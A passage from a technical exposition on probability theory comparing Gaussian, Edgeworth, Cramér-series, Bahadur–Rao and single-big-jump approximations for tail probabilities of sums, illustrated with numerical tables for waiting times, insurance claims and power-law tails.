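This term is in an exponent, so its absolute size must be small for the relative error of the probability to be small. It goes to zero when x is small compared with n^((k−1)/(2(k+1))), where k is the order of the highest cumulant we keep. With k = 2 we keep only the variance, which gives the plain Gaussian, and the power of n is 1/6. Adding skewness raises the power to 1/4, adding the fourth cumulant raises it to 3/10, and adding the fifth raises it to 1/3. The power approaches 1/2 as k increases.

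The following table applies the rule to exponential waiting times. Each entry is the x at which the first omitted term reaches 0.1, an error of about ten per cent.

| Cumulants kept up to order | Range | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (plain Gaussian) | n^(1/6) | 1.4 | 3.1 | 6.7 |
| 3 | n^(1/4) | 2.5 | 8.0 | 25 |
| 4 | n^(3/10) | 3.5 | 13.8 | 55 |
| 5 | n^(1/3) | 4.3 | 19.8 | 92 |

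With 10,000 waiting times, correcting for skewness extends the range from 3.1 to 8.0 standard deviations, where the Gaussian tail is below 10⁻¹⁵. For sums of at least that size, skewness is usually the only correction that matters at the probabilities people care about. With 100 waiting times, each additional cumulant extends the range by at most slightly more than one standard deviation. The table does not include the separate error of order x/√n, which is harmless here because λ equals x for exponential waiting times. For other distributions, this error can be larger than the omitted term.

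The same sequence of exponents appears in older work on the uncorrected Gaussian. Linnik (1961), in *Limit Theorems for Sums of Independent Variables Taking into Account Large Deviations*, used 1/6, 1/4, 3/10 and so on in a condition on the moments of one contribution. For contributions with a bounded continuous density, this condition determines whether the plain Gaussian is still accurate beyond n^(1/6). The exponents coincide because omitting a correction that is zero does not change the approximation.

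*Mod-phi convergence I* (Féray, Méliot and Nikeghbali, 2013) derives these ranges in a more general setting, which includes variables that are not sums. It gives the tail with the exponent cut off at any chosen order, and calls the zone between n^(1/6) and √n an "extended central limit theorem". It calls the change at n^(1/6), where the upper and lower tails begin to differ, a "breaking of symmetry". It also confirms the second row of the table by showing that, given suitable bounds on all the cumulants, a formula that uses only the variance and the third cumulant is accurate for all x that grow more slowly than n^(1/4).

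Some calculations don't need the correction. *Absolute deviations of the binomial about a prescribed centre* (2026) concerns the average distance between a binomial count and a fixed reference value, which depends on an integral over the whole tail. The paper uses the Gaussian up to a cut-off well short of n^(1/6), and beyond that uses Hoeffding's inequality, a cruder bound that holds at every distance. This works because the far tail contributes almost nothing to the average. It doesn't work when the quantity of interest is the probability of the far tail itself.

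### When more terms make the answer worse

The rule above applies when k is fixed and n grows. For a fixed n, adding terms helps only if the power series converges. For n waiting times, the expansion of log(1 + x/√n) converges only up to x = √n, so with 100 waiting times the series is useful up to x = 10.

For strongly skewed contributions, the limit can be much closer to the mean. In the earlier example of an insurer with 10,000 policies that each produce a claim with probability 1/1,000, the Cramér series for the number of claims converges only up to about x = 3.2, the number of standard deviations from the mean down to zero claims. The same limit applies to the upper tail because a power series converges over a symmetric interval. At six standard deviations, the partial sums of the exponent are 11.4, 0.6, 12.9 and −2.7. These give estimates of 86,000, 1.8, 380,000 and 0.07 for the ratio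 to the Gaussian tail, while the true ratio is about 760.

The expansion causes the failure, since the rate function is still finite and well behaved at this distance. Using the rate function's exact value in the exponent gives a ratio of about 470. Most of the remaining gap arises because claims come in whole numbers. When x is comparable to √n, or when the series converges poorly, it is better to use the exact rate function, as large-deviation formulas do.

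Suppose the cumulants of the standardised sum satisfy |κⱼ(Sₙ)| ≤ (j − 2)!/Δ^(j−2) for some number Δ and every j ≥ 3. Döring and colleagues prove that the series converges at least up to x = 0.3Δ. This general guarantee is conservative. For 100 waiting times the largest admissible Δ is 5, so the guarantee covers x only up to 1.5, whereas the series actually converges up to 10. A quick practical check is to compute several terms and see whether they decrease.

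### A comparison at five standard deviations

We can compare the two methods on the total of 100 waiting times. The upper tail at x = 5 is the probability of a total above 150, and the lower tail at x = −5 is the probability of a total below 50. The Gaussian gives both events the same probability, 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, but the true values are 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ for the upper tail and 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the lower tail.

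| Corrections used | Upper tail, Edgeworth | Upper tail, Cramér series | Lower tail, Edgeworth | Lower tail, Cramér series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | −9.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 2 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 3 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ | −6.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 4 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
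| Full series | – | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ | – | 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| **True value** | **5.9 × 10⁻⁶** | **5.9 × 10⁻⁶** | **3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰** | **3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰** |

In the upper tail, the Edgeworth expansion does at least as well as the Cramér series, even though its accuracy isn't guaranteed at u = 4.2. Its corrections all happen to be positive here, and they add up steadily to the right value. The Cramér series overshoots and undershoots in turn, because its terms alternate in sign and the first is far too large. With a single correction, the Cramér value is too high by a factor of three and the Edgeworth value is too low by a factor of four.

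In the lower tail, however, the Edgeworth values alternate in sign, so two of the four are negative, and even the fourth is about 270 times too large. The Cramér series approaches the true probability from above and is 20 per cent too high with four terms. It cannot give a negative probability, because it multiplies a positive number by an exponential.

The upper-tail result also depends on u being fairly moderate. When u is large, a power series for exp(u) needs well over u terms, so the required number of Edgeworth corrections grows with u. For 10,000 waiting times at 15 standard deviations, u is 11. Four Edgeworth corrections then give only 3.6 per cent of the true tail probability, whereas four terms of the Cramér series give it to within 0.2 per cent. The true probability is about 10⁻⁴⁶, too small to matter to an insurer, but the example shows how the accuracy of the two methods diverges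 when the number of contributions grows and x grows faster than n^(1/6).

If |u| is well below 1, either the Edgeworth expansion or the Cramér series will do, and one or two corrections are enough. If |u| is larger, the Cramér series is the safer default, provided that its terms are decreasing, and an Edgeworth value is reliable only if further corrections barely change it.

### Edgeworth corrections after tilting

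The two methods can also be combined. The full Cramér series is about 2 per cent too high in the upper tail at x = 5. Adding more cumulants to the exponent cannot remove this error, because it comes from treating the tilted sum as exactly Gaussian when it is slightly skewed.

Hu and colleagues correct this by applying the Edgeworth expansion to the tilted distribution. The threshold lies at the centre of the tilted distribution, where Edgeworth corrections are most accurate. For the 100 waiting times, a single correction lowers the estimate from 6.03 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.93 × 10⁻⁶, within 0.1 per cent of the true value. The same correction without tilting gave 1.5 × 10⁻⁶.

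Even with no such correction, keeping λ in the formula instead of replacing it by x gives a sharper error bound than the classical one. For contributions that meet the smoothness condition and have a finite fourth moment, the relative error is of order 1/√n instead of x/√n. The bound holds uniformly from small x up to distances proportional to √n. It requires exponential moments only on the side of the tail being approximated. An insurer can therefore use it for high totals even if the distribution has a heavy lower tail, as long as the fourth moment is finite.

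The formula needs the function K(t) and its derivatives at the tilt, whereas the Cramér series needs only a few cumulants. If the distribution of a contribution is known, the extra computation is small, since it only involves solving one equation for t and evaluating K and its derivatives there. If only estimates of the first three or four cumulants are available, one may be able to compute only the series, and sampling error in those estimates adds to the series' approximation error.

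### When only finitely many cumulants are under control

The ranges n^(1/4), n^(3/10) and so on all assume Cramér's condition, which ensures that every omitted cumulant is finite and not too large. Without this condition, the guaranteed range is much narrower, even for a formula that uses only four cumulants.

Döring and colleagues present a theorem for this case, originally due to Rudzkis, Saulis and Statulevičius. Let X be a variable with mean 0 and variance 1, such as a standardised sum, and suppose that its cumulants satisfy the bound (j − 2)!/Δ^(j−2) only for j from 3 to s + 2, where s is even and at most 2Δ². The variable need not have any exponential moments. Then for x below √s/(3√e), which is about 0.2√s,

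P(X ≥ x) = (1 − Φ(x)) · exp(L̃(x)) · (1 + error).

The function L̃ is a Cramér series with all cumulants beyond the s-th set to zero, so its coefficients up to order s are correct. The error is at most a constant times (x + 1)/√s, as long as x stays a fixed proportion below the limit.

The theorem's range now depends on the number of controlled cumulants, extending to x = 2.0 with 100 and x = 6.4 with 1,000. With ten, it extends only to x = 0.6, however many contributions the sum has. This is a severe restriction compared with n^(3/10), but some such limit is unavoidable, because no formula built from finitely many cumulants can account for a tail heavy enough for one contribution to produce the extreme value.

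The proof cannot use exponential tilting, because the mean of exp(tX) may be infinite. It instead uses the power series of the exponential cut off after s terms, with a small additional term that keeps the total weight equal to 1. The weights can be negative, so the tilted object may not be a probability distribution, but it is close enough to a Gaussian for the rest of the argument to work.

The constants make the theorem unsuitable for numerical work. For 100 waiting times, s can be at most 50 and x at most 1.4, and the constant in the error is at least 127, so the theorem allows an error many times the true probability. Guaranteeing a relative error below 100 per cent at x = 5 would require controlling close to a million cumulants and nearly two million waiting times. But the full series is accurate to 2 per cent at x = 5 with 100 waiting times. Döring and colleagues say they know of no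 application of the explicit formula for the constant. The theorem serves mainly as a step towards results for distributions between these extremes.

These distributions have finite cumulants of all orders, but the cumulants grow too fast for the Cramér series to converge. A typical example is a distribution whose tail decays like exp(−c|x|^α) with α below 1, which is slower than exponential but faster than any power. Döring and colleagues apply the theorem with the best choice of s, which increases with n. The table below gives the resulting range for sums of contributions with such tails.

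| Decay of one contribution's tail | Range of x | Cumulants beyond the variance that help |
|---|---|---|
| exp(−c\|x\|^(1/2)) | n^(1/6) | none |
| exp(−c\|x\|^(2/3)) | n^(1/4) | third |
| exp(−c\|x\|^(3/4)) | n^(3/10) | third and fourth |
| exp(−c\|x\|) (Cramér's condition) | n^(1/2) | all |

The exponents 1/6, 1/4 and 3/10 come from the rule for the number of cumulants. If the tail decays like exp(−c|x|^(2/3)), for instance, the skewness correction extends the range to n^(1/4). Adding the fourth cumulant extends it no further, because by that distance the tail of a single contribution is as important as the omitted terms.

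Linnik's paper supports these limits by proving that the plain Gaussian can be accurate in both tails up to n^a, with a below 1/2, only if the mean of exp(|X|^(4a/(2a+1))) is finite. The power is 1/2 for a = 1/6, 2/3 for a = 1/4 and 3/4 for a = 3/10, in agreement with the table. Döring and colleagues likewise stress that the limit does not result from the method of proof. For independent contributions with tails of this type, a single large contribution begins to affect the probability of an extreme sum at this distance, and cumulant corrections cannot account for that.

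## What determines the tail when the deviation grows in proportion to the number of summands?

When the deviation of the sum is proportional to n, it equals x = c√n standard deviations for a fixed c. The tail then depends on the whole distribution of a single summand, and no fixed number of cumulants is enough to describe it. The Cramér series applies only when x grows more slowly than √n, because its relative error is of order x/√n, which does not shrink when x = c√n.

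For simplicity, we assume in this section that each contribution has mean 0 and variance 1. The standardised sum then exceeds c√n exactly when the average contribution exceeds c. Subtracting 1 from a waiting time with mean 1 gives such a contribution, so c = 1 means that the waiting times average twice their mean.

### Every term of the exponent is of order n

Putting x = c√n into the series for the rate function gives

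I(c√n) = n · [ c²/2 − κ₃c³/6 − (κ₄ − 3κ₃²)c⁴/24 − … ].

The powers of √n in the denominators have cancelled, so every term is n times a constant. Write J(c) for the expression in brackets. It is the rate function of a single contribution,

J(c) = max over θ of (θc − log E[exp(θX)]),

and it doesn't depend on n. Leaving out a term of size a changes the estimated probability by a factor of exp(na) in one direction or the other, so the error grows exponentially with the number of contributions.

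For any given n, we can still reduce the error by adding cumulants if the series converges, but the number required grows with n. For waiting times at c = 1/2, bringing the first omitted term below 0.1 requires the cumulants up to the 7th when n = 100, the 12th when n = 10,000 and the 19th when n = 1,000,000.

Even this series fails in practice at c = 1, which is at the edge of its range of convergence, where the terms in the bracket are 1/2, −1/3, 1/4, −1/5 and so on. With 100 waiting times, the true tail is about 2.4 × 10⁸ times the Gaussian one. Keeping the cumulants up to the third, fourth and fifth gives estimates of 3 × 10¹⁴, 4,200 and 2 × 10¹² for this ratio. The exact rate function, J(c) = c − log(1 + c), avoids this problem and equals 0.307 at c = 1.

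### Cramér's theorem for the average

The basic result in this zone is Cramér's large-deviation theorem. For every c > 0 below the largest value that a contribution can take,

(1/n) · log P(average > c) → −J(c) as n → ∞.

*Large deviations, moderate deviations, and the KLS conjecture* (2020) states the theorem in its modern form, as a "large deviation principle" with speed n. The speed is the quantity by which we divide the logarithm of the probability to get a finite limit. This form covers upper tails and other sets of values, and the smallest value of J on a set determines how fast the set's probability decays.

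The theorem requires only that the summands be independent and identically distributed. If they have no finite exponential moment of positive order, the theorem still holds, but J(c) is zero for every c > 0, so it shows only that the probability decays more slowly than exponentially.

The theorem determines the logarithm of the probability only to leading order. *Quantum Sphere-Packing Bounds with Polynomial Prefactors* (2017) writes the probability as exp(−nJ(c) + o(n)), where o(n) is any term that grows more slowly than n. Since exp(−nJ(c)) is an upper bound on the tail for every n, the factor exp(o(n)) cannot exceed 1. But it could be 1/√n, n⁻⁵ or exp(−√n), which for n = 10,000 are 10⁻², 10⁻²⁰ and about 10⁻⁴⁴.

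The factor that Cramér's theorem omits matters in credit risk, for example. *Sharp Large Deviations and Gibbs Conditioning for Threshold Models* (2025) studies losses on a portfolio of n loans when common factors affect all the borrowers. In one class of these models, the probability of a large loss has a factor of n^(−3/2) in front of the exponential. If the common factors are fixed at their most relevant value, it has the usual n^(−1/2) instead. The exponential rate is the same in both cases, so Cramér's theorem cannot distinguish them. For 10,000 loans, the two powers of n differ by a factor of 10,000.

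### The Bahadur–Rao prefactor

Cramér proved a stronger result than the theorem that now bears his name. For summands with a partly continuous distribution, he gave the probability itself, as exp(−nJ(c))/√n times a series in powers of 1/n. He noted that the Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg had stated a special case for insurance risk in the 1920s and that Esscher had proved it. Bahadur and Rao (1960), in *On deviations of the sample mean*, removed the restriction on the distribution, extending the result to random variables "of all types" (*Probabilities of very large deviations*).

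For non-lattice contributions, meaning those whose possible values do not all lie on an evenly spaced grid, the formula is

P(average > c) ≈ exp(−nJ(c)) / (θτ√(2πn)).

Here θ is the tilt that makes the mean of a contribution equal to c, and τ is the standard deviation of the tilted contribution. We must compute both for the chosen c, but neither depends on n.

The prefactor follows from the exact identity behind exponential tilting, which gives weight exp(−θs) to an outcome whose raw sum exceeds the threshold by s. The tilted sum is centred on the threshold, with standard deviation τ√n. Only excesses up to a few times 1/θ have appreciable weight, and over that short range the Gaussian density is nearly constant at 1/(τ√(2πn)). Multiplying this density by the integral of exp(−θs), which is 1/θ, gives the prefactor 1/(θτ√(2πn)).

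The same argument shows that when a sum passes a threshold this far out, it typically exceeds it by about 1/θ, regardless of the number of summands. For waiting times at c = 1, the tilt θ is 1/2, so if 100 waiting times total more than 200, the excess is typically about 2.

The formula requires that the distance c stay fixed as n grows, that the contributions be non-lattice, and that a tilt θ with mean c exist, with the moment generating function finite slightly beyond θ. The relative error then goes to zero, and it is of order 1/n if the contributions also meet the smoothness condition for Edgeworth expansions. Fan, Grama and Liu (2012) point out in *Sharp large deviation results for sums of independent random variables* that the constant in this error depends on c, so the formula's accuracy is not guaranteed uniformly over a range of distances.

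### Ten standard deviations with 100 waiting times

For waiting times at c = 1, the tilted contribution has standard deviation τ = 2, so θτ = 1 and the prefactor is 1/√(2πn). The table compares the approximations for the probability that n waiting times average more than twice their mean. The exact values come from the gamma distribution.

| n | Distance x | True probability | exp(−nJ(c)) | Bahadur–Rao | Gaussian |
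|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.0 × 10⁻³ | 4.6 × 10⁻² | 5.9 × 10⁻³ | 7.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 100 | 10 | 1.84 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 4.72 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.88 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 6.85 × 10⁻¹³⁶ | 5.44 × 10⁻¹³⁴ | 6.86 × 10⁻¹³⁶ | 9.0 × 10⁻²²⁰ |

With 100 waiting times, the Gaussian probability is about 240 million times too small. The bare exponential is 26 times too large, and the Bahadur–Rao value is 2 per cent too large. The next term of Cramér's series multiplies the Bahadur–Rao value by 1 − 25/(12n), bringing it within 0.1 per cent of the true value.

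In the column for exp(−nJ(c)), the approximation improves on the logarithmic scale while its relative error gets worse. The difference between its logarithm and that of the true probability shrinks, as Cramér's theorem implies, from 42 per cent for 10 waiting times to 10 per cent for 100 and 1.4 per cent for 1,000. Over the same range, the bound rises from 9 to 79 times the true probability.

The Gaussian's error in this example comes almost entirely from the exponent. Far from the mean, the Gaussian tail is close to exp(−x²/2)/(x√(2π)), and at x = c√n its prefactor is 1/(c√(2πn)). For waiting times, θτ equals c, so this is also the Bahadur–Rao prefactor. But the Gaussian exponent is 0.5n instead of 0.307n, and the difference of 0.193n is a factor of about 2.4 × 10⁸ at n = 100.

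### When the sum moves in steps

If the contributions take values on a grid with spacing d, the tilted sum has no density near the threshold. We then add up the probabilities of separate values, and a geometric series takes the place of the integral. *Some Refinements of Large Deviation Tail Probabilities* (2012) gives the resulting formula for the probability that the average is at least c, where c is a value that the average can take. It replaces θ in the prefactor by

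(1 − exp(−θd))/d,

which tends to θ as the spacing shrinks.

The spacing has to be that of the coarsest grid containing all the values. The sum of a fixed number of fair plus-or-minus-one steps is always even or always odd, so the right spacing is 2, and *Mod-phi convergence I* notes that the formula for whole-number values fails in this case.

The probability that 100 fair ±1 steps total at least 60 is 5.58 × 10⁻¹⁰. Here c = 0.6 and the tilt is log 2. The lattice formula with d = 2 gives 5.66 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is 1.5 per cent too high. With d = 1 it gives 4.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the non-lattice formula gives 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, little more than half the true value. Taking more steps at the same c would not reduce the last two relative errors, because the prefactor is wrong by a fixed proportion in each case.

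### Why a moderate deviation principle is not enough

Closer to the mean, in the moderate-deviation zone, the logarithm of the probability behaves in a much simpler way. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) states the moderate deviation principle for independent contributions that satisfy Cramér's condition. In the present notation, choose any sequence bₙ that goes to infinity more slowly than √n. Then for every y > 0,

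(1/bₙ²) · log P(Sₙ > ybₙ) → −y²/2.

Under the principle, the ratio of the logarithm of the tail probability to −x²/2 tends to 1, where x = ybₙ. Throughout the zone, the rate is Gaussian and depends on the summands only through their variance. The result covers, for example, deviations of the raw sum proportional to n^(2/3) or n^(0.9).

But the Gaussian probability can be wrong by a growing factor over most of this zone. For skewed contributions, the logarithm of the ratio between the true and Gaussian tails is about κ₃x³/(6√n). Dividing this by the Gaussian exponent x²/2 gives κ₃x/(3√n), which goes to zero whenever x is small compared with √n, so the principle holds. The difference between the logarithms still goes to infinity once x grows faster than n^(1/6). For example, at x = n^(1/3), the relative error of the logarithm shrinks like n^(−1/6), while the Gaussian probability is off by a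 factor of about exp(κ₃√n/6).

Cramér's 1938 paper compares the two zones. When x is small compared with √n, the logarithms of the true and Gaussian tails agree to leading order. At x = c√n, the ratio of the true logarithm to the Gaussian one tends to 2J(c)/c², which is generally not 1. For waiting times at c = 1, the limit is 0.614, and the ratio is already 0.637 with 100 waiting times. The Gaussian formula therefore becomes inaccurate for the probability itself when x reaches order n^(1/6), but for the logarithm only when x reaches order √n.

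The same change of rate occurs for variables that are not defined as sums. *Random convex chains through the lens of analytic combinatorics* (2025) studies the number of vertices of a random convex chain, a polygonal path determined by n random points. Here log n corresponds to the number of summands. The vertex count has the Gaussian rate x²/2 on moderate scales, but for deviations proportional to log n it has a rate function that the paper calls "fundamentally different".

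The moderate deviation principle holds under weak conditions because it requires little accuracy. *Moderate deviations via cumulants* (2010) derives it from bounds on the cumulants that allow heavier tails than Cramér's condition does, and also applies it to dependent variables. The rate function in a moderate deviation principle "may or may not reflect the limiting distribution" (*Limit theorems for random points in a simplex*, 2020), so one should not infer the shape of the central distribution from it.

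### Identical cumulants, different tails

Two distributions can share any given number of cumulants and still have different rate functions. For example, a summand that takes the values −√3, 0 and √3 with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 has the same first five cumulants as a standard Gaussian. Its odd moments are zero by symmetry, its second moment is 3 × 1/3 = 1 and its fourth is 9 × 1/3 = 3, so its third, fourth and fifth cumulants are all zero. Its sixth moment is 9, compared with 15 for the Gaussian, so its sixth cumulant is −6 instead of zero.

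If we knew only the first five cumulants, we would have no reason to correct the Gaussian approximation. In the moderate-deviation zone, it remains accurate as long as x is small compared with n^(1/3). For 100 contributions at x = 10, the Gaussian tail is still only about 1.4 times the true one, whereas for waiting times the Gaussian tail was 240 million times too small at the same n and x.

The agreement worsens as n grows with c fixed at 1, because the rate function J(1) is 0.5071, slightly above the Gaussian value of 0.5. The Gaussian tail therefore becomes too large by a factor that grows roughly like exp(0.0071n). At n = 1,000 this factor is about 1,800, although its exact value depends on where the threshold falls between two possible totals.

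The difference is easiest to see at c = √3, the largest value the average can take. The average equals √3 only if every contribution does, which has probability 6⁻ⁿ, so J(√3) is log 6, or 1.79, compared with the Gaussian value of 1.5. For 100 contributions, the true probability of reaching √3 is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷⁸, while the Gaussian formula gives 1.6 × 10⁻⁶⁷, about 100 billion times too large.

Matching more moments only moves the point where the approximation fails farther out. The three values and their probabilities come from Gauss–Hermite quadrature, which replaces an integral over the Gaussian with a weighted sum over a few points. With m points, the method matches the first 2m − 1 moments. Ten points match nineteen moments, but the average of such contributions can never exceed 4.86. For any finite number of cumulants, we can find a contribution that matches the Gaussian in all of them but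 has zero probability beyond some finite value.

Estimating the tail at a fixed c therefore requires knowing E[exp(θX)] at a tilt θ that does not shrink as n grows. This mean depends heavily on how often a contribution takes unusually large values, and a few cumulants describe that frequency poorly. If we have only a sample of contributions, it may contain few or none of the values that matter most for the tilted distribution.

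### One formula from the centre to the large-deviation zone

The Bahadur–Rao formula requires a fixed c and becomes useless near the mean, where θ goes to zero and the estimate goes to infinity. The classical Cramér formula has the opposite limitation. The tilted formula from the previous section, which keeps λ = θτ√n instead of replacing it by x, covers both ranges:

P(Sₙ > x) ≈ exp(−nJ(c)) · exp(λ²/2) · (1 − Φ(λ)), with c = x/√n.

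For large λ, the product of the last two factors is close to 1/(λ√(2π)), and the formula becomes the Bahadur–Rao approximation. Closer to the mean, it reduces to Cramér's result.

Hu and colleagues proved that the error in this formula is at most of order 1/√n, uniformly over 0 < x ≤ m√n. Here m is the mean of a contribution after tilting by a fixed amount, and the tilt can be any amount below the point where the exponential moments become infinite. For waiting times, we can make m as large as we like by tilting further, so the theorem covers every fixed multiple of √n. They also proved, without the smoothness condition, that the relative error goes to zero uniformly over the same range for all non-lattice contributions with a finite third absolute moment, but this version gives no rate of convergence.

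The benefit is visible for 100 waiting times at three distances:

| Distance x | True probability | Bahadur–Rao | Error | Uniform formula | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.158 | 0.250 | +58% | 0.164 | +3.4% |
| 5 | 5.92 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.26 × 10⁻⁶ | +5.6% | 6.03 × 10⁻⁶ | +1.8% |
| 10 | 1.84 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.88 × 10⁻¹⁵ | +2.0% | 1.86 × 10⁻¹⁵ | +1.0% |

If we know the moment generating function of a summand, we can use the uniform formula without deciding which zone a given n and x belong to. The result is still asymptotic, because the theorem does not give the constant in the error term.

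Fan and colleagues give explicit constants for a close variant that uses x in place of λ in the last two factors. Their theorem applies to contributions whose moments satisfy Bernstein's condition, a quantitative form of Cramér's, and it holds for x up to a fixed fraction of √n. For waiting times the two variants coincide, and the fraction is 1/12. The theorem needs about 55 million waiting times to guarantee a relative error below ten per cent at ten standard deviations. Fair steps allow a smaller constant, so about 610,000 are enough. The guarantee is very conservative, since the actual error for 100 waiting times at that distance is 1 per cent. For a moderate n, a direct numerical check is more informative.

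## When does a single large summand decide the tail?

A sum can be extreme because many summands are each slightly larger than usual, or because one summand is enormous and the rest are ordinary. The formulas so far describe only the first case. When the second is more likely, the sum is in the single-big-jump regime, and its tail depends on the tail of one summand instead of on cumulants.

Suppose again that each of the n contributions has mean 0 and variance 1, so that the standardised sum exceeds x when the raw sum exceeds x√n. The sum can exceed this threshold by two routes. If all the contributions shift slightly, the logarithm of the probability is about −x²/2. If one contribution X makes the whole jump, the logarithm is log P(X > x√n) + log n, where log n is added because any of the n contributions could be the one that jumps. The more likely route accounts for most of the probability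 that the sum exceeds the threshold.

Single jumps matter only for tails heavier than exponential. If the tail of a contribution falls like exp(−y^α), one jump of size y has probability roughly exp(−y^α), while two jumps of half the size have probability roughly exp(−2^(1−α)·y^α). When α is above 1, the two smaller jumps are more likely, and repeated splitting leads back to the collective route. When α is below 1 (a stretched-exponential or Weibull tail), one large jump is more likely than any split. The two exponents are equal at α = 1, the borderline of Cramér's condition.

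### Equating the costs

With a stretched-exponential tail, a single jump past the threshold costs (x√n)^α. Setting this equal to x² and ignoring constants gives x^(2−α) = n^(α/2), so the crossover is at

x = n^(α/(2(2−α))).

This is the limit that the method of cumulants gave for such tails, but here it follows from comparing two probabilities.

The calculation leaves out log n, which is negligible compared with a power of n as n grows. At n = 10,000, however, including it multiplies the single-jump estimate by 10,000, so the crossover can come well before the point the formula gives.

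The crossover also explains why corrections from the Cramér series matter only for α above 1/2. Skewness alone makes the Gaussian approximation fail at exponent 1/6. The jump exponent α/(2(2−α)) is greater than this exactly when α is greater than 1/2. If α is 1/2 or less, single jumps take over no later than the distance at which skewness starts to matter, so a skewness correction is negligible within the Gaussian range and doesn't help beyond it. If α lies between 1/2 and 1, there is an interval beyond n^(1/6) in which many summands together still produce the extreme sum, and the correction is needed there.

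### A Gaussian plus a small heavy-tailed term

Döring and colleagues use an elementary example to show why this limit is not an artefact of the proof. They take a standard Gaussian variable Z and an independent non-negative variable Y with P(Y > y) = exp(−y^α), and consider Z + εY for small ε. The term εY represents a single summand, which has weight 1/√n after standardisation.

Since Y is never negative, P(Z + εY > x) is at least P(Z > x) for every x. It is also at least the probability that Z is positive and εY alone exceeds x, which is ½·exp(−(x/ε)^α). The exponents of these two lower bounds are equal when x²/2 = (x/ε)^α, which gives a crossover at x of order ε^(−α/(2−α)). With ε = 1/√n, this is the limit derived above. The range of the Gaussian approximation cannot be extended past this limit, because the second bound is far larger than the Gaussian tail there.

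For α = 1/2 and ε = 0.01, the Gaussian and jump exponents are equal at x = 7.4. At x = 10, the Gaussian tail is about 10⁻²³, while the jump bound is 9 × 10⁻¹⁵. Numerical integration gives a true probability of about 8 × 10⁻¹⁴, billions of times the Gaussian value.

The low-order cumulants barely reflect this. Z + εY has skewness 0.0006 and fourth cumulant 0.0003. At x = 10 their correction terms are about 0.10 and 0.14, which would suggest that the Gaussian tail is too small by less than 30 per cent.

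### Power-law tails

If P(X > y) falls like y^(−a), a single jump is much cheaper, because its cost grows only logarithmically. The probability that one of n contributions exceeds x√n is about n(x√n)^(−a), so the cost is (a/2 − 1)·log n + a·log x. For large n the first term dominates, and setting it equal to x²/2 gives the boundary

x = √((a − 2) log n).

This requires a to be above 2, so that the variance is finite. With 10,000 contributions, the boundary is about 3.0 standard deviations for a = 3 and 5.3 for a = 5. With a trillion, it is only 5.3 for a = 3.

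A theorem of S. V. Nagaev covers both sides of the boundary with one formula:

P(Sₙ > x) ≈ (1 − Φ(x)) + n·P(X > x√n).

Mikosch and Yslas (2019) state the formula for x ≥ 1 and contributions with a finite moment of some order above 2 in *Gumbel and Fréchet convergence of the maxima of independent random walks*. Each term has a relative error that goes to zero. The Gaussian term dominates below the boundary, and the single-jump term dominates above it. The formula has no term for two large jumps because the probability of two large jumps is at most half the square of the single-jump term, as Chong and Borovkov (2025) explain in *Large deviation probabilities for sums of censored random variables*.

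The boundary formula tends to be too low for moderate n because it drops the a·log x term and all constants. The following table is for 10,000 symmetric contributions with P(|X| > y) = (b/y)^a for y ≥ b, where b is chosen to make the variance 1.

| Distance x | Gaussian tail | n × single tail, a = 3 | n × single tail, a = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
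| 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 6 | 9.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 8 | 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.3 × 10⁻¹² |

The two terms are equal at x = 4.2 for a = 3 and at x = 6.7 for a = 5, somewhat beyond the respective boundaries of 3.0 and 5.3. For a = 3, an event with a probability of one in a billion under the Gaussian approximation has a true probability of several in a million.

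A cumulant check can be very misleading. When a = 5, the Gaussian tail at x = 8 is several thousand times too small, but the correction term would reduce it by a further 2 per cent, because the contributions have zero skewness and a fourth cumulant of −1.2.

The severity of an extreme event changes as well. When a thin-tailed sum exceeds eight standard deviations, the overshoot is typically about an eighth of a standard deviation. With a power-law tail, the typical overshoot is proportional to the threshold. For a = 3, a sum that exceeds eight standard deviations has about a one in eight chance of exceeding sixteen. An insurer with such claims that assumed a thin tail would underestimate both the frequency and the size of a disaster.

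If all we know is that E|X|^s is finite for some s above 2, the Gaussian ratio converges for x up to √((s − 2) log n), a range that Mikosch and Yslas credit to R. Michel, who improved an earlier result of Nagaev's. This range cannot be extended in general, because power laws provide counterexamples. For n = 10,000, it ends at x = 4.3 with four finite moments and x = 8.6 with ten, but at a fixed n skewness can make the approximation inaccurate at much smaller x.

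If a is below 2, the variance is infinite, so the sum cannot be standardised and has no Gaussian range. The single-jump formula then holds at all distances much larger than the sum's typical size.

### When contributions have a cap

Insurers often limit their exposure to large claims by buying stop-loss cover, in which a reinsurer pays the part of a month's claims above an agreed amount. Chong and Borovkov study how this cover affects the tail of the sum when the monthly totals have a power-law tail. With a fixed cap M, the contributions are bounded and Cramér's condition holds, so large sums eventually come from many months together rather than from a single one. They let M grow with n faster than √(n log n) to represent the high limits usual in practice.

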